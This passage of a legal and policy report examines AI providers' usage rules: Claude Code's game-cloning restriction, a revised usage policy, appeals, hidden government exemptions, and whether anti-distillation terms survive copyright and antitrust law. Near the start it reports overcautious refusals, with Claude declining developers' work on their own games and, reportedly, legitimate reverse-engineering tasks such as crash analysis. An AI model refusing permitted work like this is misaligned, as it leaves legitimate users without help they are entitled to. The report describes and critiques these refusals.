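Game studios had reason to want some protection. Bhutia's *Why Anthropic Stopped Claude From Cloning Games* describes hobbyists using AI to combine a Batman game with a Spider-Man one, and to make *World of Warcraft* playable in a web browser. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* reports that some developers have faced extortion from scammers who threatened to turn their demos into complete games before the developers could release the originals.

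But the rule covers more than infringement. Copyright generally protects a game's code, art and story, not its rules of play, so a programmer who rebuilds an old strategy game with new code, new art and a new name may not be infringing copyright. The rule also hinders preservation. Bhutia cites an estimate that 87% of games released before 2010 are "critically endangered", and hobbyists keep some of them playable by rebuilding them for modern machines.

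Tom's Hardware also reports that many developers complained of Claude refusing to work on their own projects. Claude usually can't check who owns a game, so a studio that asks for help remaking its own 1998 title looks to it much like a stranger who wants to copy the game.

Complaints about reverse engineering (working out how finished software functions) are harder to trace to a particular rule. Blake (2026), in *Claude Code Now Blocks Replication of Existing Games*, reports refusals to analyse Windows crash files and to remove unwanted software from smart televisions. Anthropic has not confirmed that the game rule caused these refusals, and the rule mentions only games. A separate cybersecurity safeguard could be responsible. Anthropic's policy seems to allow this work, since it permits security research on systems that the user owns.

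The game rule protects both studios and Anthropic. Blake points out that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books, so it has an obvious interest in avoiding another. But Anthropic doesn't sell games, and the rule doesn't shield its products from competition. Studios are only partly protected, because Anthropic put the rule in Claude Code's prompt, and somebody who uses Opus 5.5 through a different tool may never encounter it.

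Anthropic adjusted its game-cloning rule within days. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban* reports that Claude will now offer to build an original game in the requested genre. The offer is useful to someone who wanted any space shooter, but it doesn't help someone preserve a particular one.

### The usage policy of November 2026

Anthropic published a new usage policy on 8 October that took effect on 12 November. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compares it with the September 2025 version.

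| Subject | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic may act | When it learns of a violation | When it suspects one |
| What it may do | Slow, suspend or end access | The same, or warn the user or limit access |
| Fake websites meant to sway search engines and AI answers | No specific ban | Ban |
| Political targeting based on personal profiles | Ban | No specific ban |
| Automatically generated content for publication | Human review and disclosure of AI use | No longer on the high-risk list |
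| High-risk uses | Seven broad categories | 11 named areas and six kinds of physical action |

The policy is now stricter on deception and looser on some political and media work. A campaign may use Claude to write a different honest message for each voter, but not to create a fake local newspaper that praises its candidate. This distinction is reasonable if the harm lies in deceiving people, although accurate messages can still be manipulative when a campaign knows enough about each voter.

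For high-risk decisions, such as approving a loan or rejecting a job applicant, a qualified person must review Claude's recommendation, and the person affected must know that AI was involved. If Claude controls equipment that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to stop it at any time. Because Anthropic requires a kind of human control from warehouse operators too, its position on autonomous weapons looks less like a special objection to the military.

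The change from knowledge to suspicion gives customers less protection. Investigators are rarely certain, and waiting until they are could let a real attack continue, so the new standard has a safety justification. But under it, Anthropic may close the account of a customer who has done nothing wrong. A business in that position could argue that its contract requires more than suspicion because it refers to a reasonable belief.

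### Exceptions and appeals

Customers can apply in advance to have some limits relaxed. Anthropic offers a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, which give approved applicants adjusted safeguards. A security firm that analyses malware could apply to the first. Anthropic can also authorise customers to train models on outputs or to test its safeguards by trying to defeat them. It has no comparable programme for game preservation, and the policy sets no deadline for deciding any of these requests.

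The policy explains how to report inaccurate or harmful answers, but it includes no procedure for appealing a suspension and no right to a reviewer who wasn't involved in the original decision. Some safeguards have their own arrangements, such as the appeals that Anthropic promised API customers when Fable 5 blocked requests about frontier AI development. Osmani told game developers to send him projects that were wrongly refused.

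Osmani's offer was helpful, but messaging one employee on social media does not replace an appeals process. A small studio may not know about him, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many people wrote to him or how many refusals he reversed. A proper appeals process matters more than it did under the old policy because Anthropic can now suspend people on suspicion.

### Exceptions that the public can't see

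Government customers can obtain much larger exceptions. Under the usage policy, Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to an agency's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges that the remaining limits and safeguards are adequate. The policy doesn't name the agencies or list the restrictions that Anthropic has changed for them.

This makes the published rules hard to rely on. Anthropic's policy forbids using Claude for battlefield management or for tracking people without their consent, but a reader can't tell from it whether either ban applies to a particular agency. The dispute with the Defense Department showed how far an agency's terms can differ from the published policy, since Anthropic had been ready to lift all but two of its restrictions. Without the lawsuit, the public would have known much less about which limits remained.

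Secret exceptions also make it easier for a developer to give in to a customer. If Anthropic had quietly dropped the surveillance limit in a classified contract, its employees and customers might never have found out, and the company would have faced few consequences for breaking its word. Defending the limit in public made it more credible, because dropping it afterward would have been embarrassing.

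Anthropic has some good reasons to keep its contracts confidential. Publishing a detailed contract could reveal what an intelligence agency is working on, and the government may forbid it. But Anthropic could disclose which kinds of restriction it has relaxed without naming any operation. Every three months, it could also publish a statement that it has exempted no customer from its limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the statement stopped appearing, outsiders would know to ask why, even if Anthropic could not legally tell them.

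## Whether the clauses are enforceable and lawful

A provider can close a customer's account on its own, but it needs a court to collect damages or to stop a company from using outputs it has already gathered. Henderson and Lemley argue that US courts will often refuse either remedy, especially when the provider is enforcing a ban on competing. A ban that is enforceable under contract law might still break competition law.

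### Why nobody may own an output

Software companies usually enforce their licences through copyright. If a developer releases a program for non-commercial use only, a business that copies it for profit infringes the copyright, and the developer can sue. Henderson and Lemley argue that AI developers can't use copyright to restrict how people use their models' outputs, because US copyright protects only works with a human author.

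They rely on guidance that the US Copyright Office issued in March 2023. The Office compares a prompt to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist. When a user asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the model determines the rhymes and the words, so the poem has no human author. Someone who rewrites the poem can own what they add. The developer had no creative part in the poem, so its claim is even weaker than the user's.

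The same reasoning probably applies to a model's parameters, because an automated process sets them. This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers can't close anyone's account. When copies of Meta's Llama model spread online in 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown requests to sites that hosted them, but it gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the requests.

### How copyright law can override a contract

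Without a copyright, a developer has to rely on its contract. A customer who clicked "agree" and pays for an API has almost certainly made one. The harder question is whether federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", that contract.

Contract law is state law, and section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights equivalent to copyright, such as a right to control copying. It can do so even when nobody owns the material. Congress left facts and ideas free for everyone to use, and letting companies restrict them by contract would defeat that purpose.

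Courts disagree about how far federal copyright law overrides contract terms. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that barred buyers of a telephone database from using it commercially. It reasoned that a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only the people who agree to it.

The federal appeals court in New York reached a different result in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, had sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that Genius was really trying to control copying, which copyright law governs. Henderson and Lemley call this "almost exactly the same scenario" as distillation, because an AI developer also uses its terms to control the copying of text it doesn't own.

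Federal law also overrides state law that obstructs its purposes. Judge William Alsup, a trial judge in California, applied this rule in May 2024 to claims by the social media company X against Bright Data, which had collected and sold public posts. He reasoned that X had only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts, so it had no right to exclude others from them. Enforcing X's terms would also have blocked fair use, which is copying that the law allows without permission, and restricted material that Congress had left free for anyone to use. Henderson and Lemley think bans on training competitors have all three faults. They add that AI developers themselves rely on fair use when copyright owners sue them over training data.

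Their argument works better against some clauses than others. OpenAI's ban on using output is close to a ban on copying, but Anthropic's section D.4 covers use of the service itself. If an engineer asks Claude how to organise a rival note-taking app and copies none of the answer, Anthropic's complaint isn't about copying, so copyright law is less likely to override the clause. But the more a clause looks like a plain ban on competing, the more open it is to challenge under competition law.

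### The case for enforcing the terms

The facts in the cases against enforcement differ from distillation in ways that help AI developers. Bright Data collected posts that X displayed to the public, whereas a distiller uses a private service that computes each answer at a cost. Alsup also distinguished X's standard terms from a contract that two sophisticated companies had negotiated. A large bank's negotiated agreement with OpenAI might therefore be enforceable even under his approach.

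The precedents are also fairly weak, because the Genius ruling was a summary order, which doesn't bind later courts, and Alsup's decision doesn't bind other judges. Henderson and Lemley cite a 2017 survey by the legal scholar Guy Rub, who found that five federal appeals courts generally let such contracts stand. One of them covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, though Henderson and Lemley think that court may be changing its position. They acknowledge that no court has decided whether text without a human author falls within the area that copyright law governs. If it doesn't, section 301 might not apply to outputs.

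There is also a policy argument for enforcement. A developer that spends billions of dollars on a model can lose part of its advantage to a customer that spends a few thousand on queries. If contracts can't prevent this, developers may keep their best models to themselves.

The opposing worry is that standard terms let companies write their own law. Nancy Kim, in *AI and the Fine Print Disruption of Copyright*, calls such terms "private legislation" that can shift intellectual property rights on a mass scale. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, argue more broadly that AI providers can use terms to opt out of existing law. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid.

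"The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions" concedes that courts may enforce some terms against people who actually agreed to them. A claim against a paying customer that distilled a model looks stronger than the word "mirage" suggests, though a developer would be unwise to bring it in New York.

### People who never agreed

A contract doesn't bind outsiders, which is why the Apache review could accept Claude's code. This can also help people who train models. Suppose a contractor posts 50,000 of Claude's answers online, and a start-up that has never had an Anthropic account trains a chatbot on them. Anthropic might have a claim against the contractor under D.4 for supporting a competitor, but it has no contract with the start-up. Henderson and Lemley point out that data workers sometimes add model outputs to datasets without telling anyone, so the start-up may not know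 where the text came from.

Other laws offer developers little help. Trade secret law allows reverse engineering, and a distiller doesn't need to steal a model's parameters or break into a server, as the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* explains. Some courts had applied the main federal law against hacking to anyone who broke a website's terms, but in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people allowed into a system don't break that law merely by misusing what they find there.

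Fake accounts could change the outcome of a case. Henderson and Lemley expect claims to succeed more often against people who get around a login system. *License to Distill*, an analysis by the investment firm Variant of the claims Anthropic could bring, also treats banned users separately. Anthropic might therefore have a better case against a laboratory that returned under false names after a ban than against a start-up that bought access openly.

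A developer that won in court might still gain little. It would have to prove how much business it lost to the copy, and Anthropic's standard contract excludes lost profits anyway. An order to stop using the copied model would help more but would be hard to enforce against a company with few assets in the United States.

### Rules against harm

Henderson and Lemley are more open to courts enforcing narrow responsible-use terms than bans on competing. They imagine a group that uses ChatGPT to write replies to real people's posts as part of a disinformation campaign. The group copies outputs, but OpenAI would be suing over the deception, which copyright law doesn't address. Copyright law is therefore less likely to preempt this claim than one over training a rival model, and enforcing it would do more good.

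They don't want courts to enforce every rule of this kind. A blanket ban on medical diagnosis, for example, could do more harm than good, and a company could present a commercial restriction as a responsible one. OpenAI's new section on substitute models would test the distinction between responsible and commercial restrictions, because it gives a safety reason for restricting what customers may do with copied text. A judge would have to decide whether the safety reason outweighed the restriction.

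Henderson and Lemley also warn that companies may enforce their anticompetitive terms "long before" the more socially useful ones, because they have more to gain. The record so far is mixed. Anthropic's best-known cutoffs, of OpenAI and xAI, concerned competition. But OpenAI had already banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips in January 2024, citing its usage policies. In December 2024, Microsoft sued people who had used stolen credentials to get past the safeguards on its Azure OpenAI service and make harmful images. No provider is known to have sued over competitive use before then.

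### The missing test case

No developer appears to have sued over distillation or competitive use since Henderson and Lemley released their draft in December 2024. The version they published in 2025 still reported no such case. ITPro's *DeepSeek accused of training its models on OpenAI’s content* reports that OpenAI said it had evidence of a breach of its terms, but no lawsuit seems to have followed. According to Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else’s Work*, Anthropic has not accused its Chinese competitors of anything "definitively illegal", only of breaking its terms. Some disputes may have ended in private settlements or arbitration.

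A lack of proof can't be the only reason, because Musk admitted under oath that xAI had partly used OpenAI's models. Henderson and Lemley suggest another reason. AI companies collect training data from websites whose terms may forbid it, so if one of them won a case against a distiller, those websites could use the precedent against it. AI companies benefit now because it isn't always clear when such website terms bind anyone. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (Atkinson, 2025) observes that the terms are only loosely enforced because of this uncertainty.

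Rival developers do sue each other over matters other than these clauses. Claims Journal's *Musk’s xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025) describes a suit xAI filed in September 2025, accusing OpenAI of hiring employees to obtain secrets.

The closest thing to a test case is Fastcase's November 2025 lawsuit against Alexi, an AI legal research company, over data from a legal database. LawNext's *Fastcase Files Lawsuit Against Alexi Over Alleged Data Misuse and Trademark Infringement* (2025) reports that Fastcase accused Alexi of using data it had received under a limited licence to build a competing product. Alexi denies wrongdoing. In a letter quoted in Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025), it argued that the licence was "never to preclude" using the data as source material for generative AI.

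Fastcase wants the court to order Alexi to pay damages and destroy its trained model's parameters, according to LawFuel's *Clio's Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks*. If the court ordered the destruction, AI developers would have a reason to seek the same remedy against distillers. The comparison is imperfect because the two companies had a specific licence for a database, and Fastcase also alleges trademark and trade secret violations. But nobody owns the text of court opinions, so the case could show how willing judges are to enforce a contract over text that is free to copy.

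### What a competition claim would have to prove

California voids contracts that restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful business. The state applies this rule strictly to employees, but its Supreme Court held in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that courts must judge restraints between businesses by the rule of reason, which means deciding whether the restraint harms competition more than it helps. In that case, a drug company had ended its partnership with Ixchel under a settlement with Biogen.

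A start-up therefore can't defeat D.4 just by pointing out that it forbids competition. It would have to show a harmful effect on a market, for example that software companies couldn't get comparable models elsewhere. Anthropic could reply that the clause encourages it to sell access to models it would otherwise keep private.

Federal law offers two ways to challenge the clauses. The first covers agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually weigh their effects in a similar way. Henderson and Lemley think competitive-use clauses are vulnerable here, because courts are more suspicious of a company that sells only to customers who promise not to compete than of one that refuses to sell. In 2024, a court let a lawsuit proceed that accused LinkedIn of giving better data access to companies that had made such promises. D.4 is milder than a promise not to compete, since a customer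 may still build a competitor with another company's model.

Safety might not be a strong defence for Anthropic. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe construction. It held that a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Anthropic could still argue that it was preventing misuse of its product, but the claim that rivals would build dangerous systems sooner is close to the argument the Court rejected.

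The second federal route is monopoly law. A challenger would have to define a market, show that the provider has monopoly power in it, and prove that the provider gained or kept that power by excluding rivals rather than by offering a better product. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2004 that even a monopolist is usually free to choose its customers.

Market share matters because a company can't do much damage by refusing to sell if its customers can easily buy elsewhere. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites estimates that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on models at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The estimates come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. US courts seldom find monopoly power below a 50% share and often expect considerably more, so on these figures none of the three has monopoly power. A challenger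 could propose a narrower market, such as models good enough for professional programming, but would have to prove that customers had no reasonable substitute.

European law is somewhat more favourable to challengers. The EU forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. Its courts presume that a company is dominant if its market share is about 50% or more, and the European Commission considers dominance unlikely below 40%. Anthropic would be at the edge of that range if its share of the relevant European market matched Menlo's estimate.

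Dominance alone is legal, so the challenger must also prove abuse. When a dominant company refuses to supply a rival, EU courts have traditionally found abuse only if the rival can't do without the product, the refusal would eliminate competition, and the company has no objective justification. In February 2025, the EU's top court relaxed the first requirement for platforms that a company has opened to outside developers. The case concerned Google's refusal to let an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its software for car displays. An AI company's API is arguably such a platform, which could help the maker of a note-taking app. The ruling still allows refusals that protect a platform's security, so an AI company with a real safety reason would have a defence.

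### Proposals to require equal treatment

Because existing US law offers little protection, some researchers want new rules. *AI Neutrality*, a Vanderbilt University report (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), proposes forbidding model providers from unreasonably discriminating among "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, quality or access to new versions. The rule would also count the provider's own products as customers, so Anthropic couldn't give Claude Code better access to Claude than a comparable coding tool gets.

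The draft law is based partly on a 1934 rule for telephone companies. It would also stop providers from using customers' confidential information to compete with them, and from favouring affiliated companies when computing capacity is short. Providers could still charge different prices for different levels of service and refuse to supply companies controlled by foreign adversaries.

Ramzanali and Rajan write that the Federal Trade Commission could also issue such a rule, courts could impose it on companies that lose antitrust cases, or providers could adopt it voluntarily. They prefer legislation because regulators would face lawsuits over their authority, and companies have little reason to limit themselves. Brookings supports the proposal but thinks Congress is unlikely to act.

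Brookings also raises the main economic objection, that customers can switch. A coding tool that lost Claude in early 2026 could turn to OpenAI, Google or a cheap Chinese open-weight model. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that even a temporary leader can do lasting harm in a fast-moving market. A start-up that loses the best model for three months may also lose its users, who won't necessarily return when another developer takes the lead. But this reply is weaker when several models are about equally good.

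Much would also depend on how courts interpret "similarly situated." Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have stopped Anthropic from restricting Windsurf's access to Claude. But Anthropic could argue that a company about to join OpenAI is not similarly situated to an independent one. If courts agreed, the rule would not have prevented the Windsurf restriction that inspired it.

The proposal also has a safety problem. Developers distil their own models, so a rival could argue that a provider unfairly favours itself by banning others from distilling them. Anthropic might also have to defend its decision to offer Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Ramzanali and Rajan want exceptions for misuse and security risks, but their draft doesn't clearly provide them. It says that nothing in the law shall "require" a provider to protect against malicious activity, but they presumably meant that nothing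 shall prevent a provider from doing so.

Congress could fix this by expressly allowing providers to ban distillation and to restrict dangerous models to vetted customers, provided they apply the same standards to everyone. The law would then protect the maker of contract-review software from losing access for competing with its provider, and the provider could still stop anyone from copying its model.

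### The lawsuit over a joint slowdown

A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 raises a different question, because it concerns an alleged agreement among competitors. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google in federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to coordinate* (2026), they allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

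The plaintiffs rely largely on public statements from 12 September, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down together and the leaders of the other companies responded favourably. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* also describes the alleged deal as public. The plaintiffs will have to show that these statements amounted to an agreement, since companies don't make one by separately deciding to slow down or by praising the same idea.

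Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin work, and that reply could help the plaintiffs. If the court finds an agreement, the companies will have to overcome the 1978 engineering decision to defend it on safety grounds.

The reported claims don't concern competitive-use clauses. The plaintiffs are subscribers who say they are getting less for their money, and none is described as a business that lost access for building a rival. A ruling for either side wouldn't decide whether D.4 is lawful. The fact that several developers have similar clauses doesn't prove an agreement between them, although evidence that they had coordinated the wording would be serious.

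The case matters more for safety commitments that depend on cooperation. If OpenAI kept its Charter pledge to stop competing with a safer project and assist it, OpenAI and that project would need an agreement, and a customer could challenge the agreement on similar grounds. A developer that wants to keep such a promise therefore has good reason to seek a legal exemption in advance.
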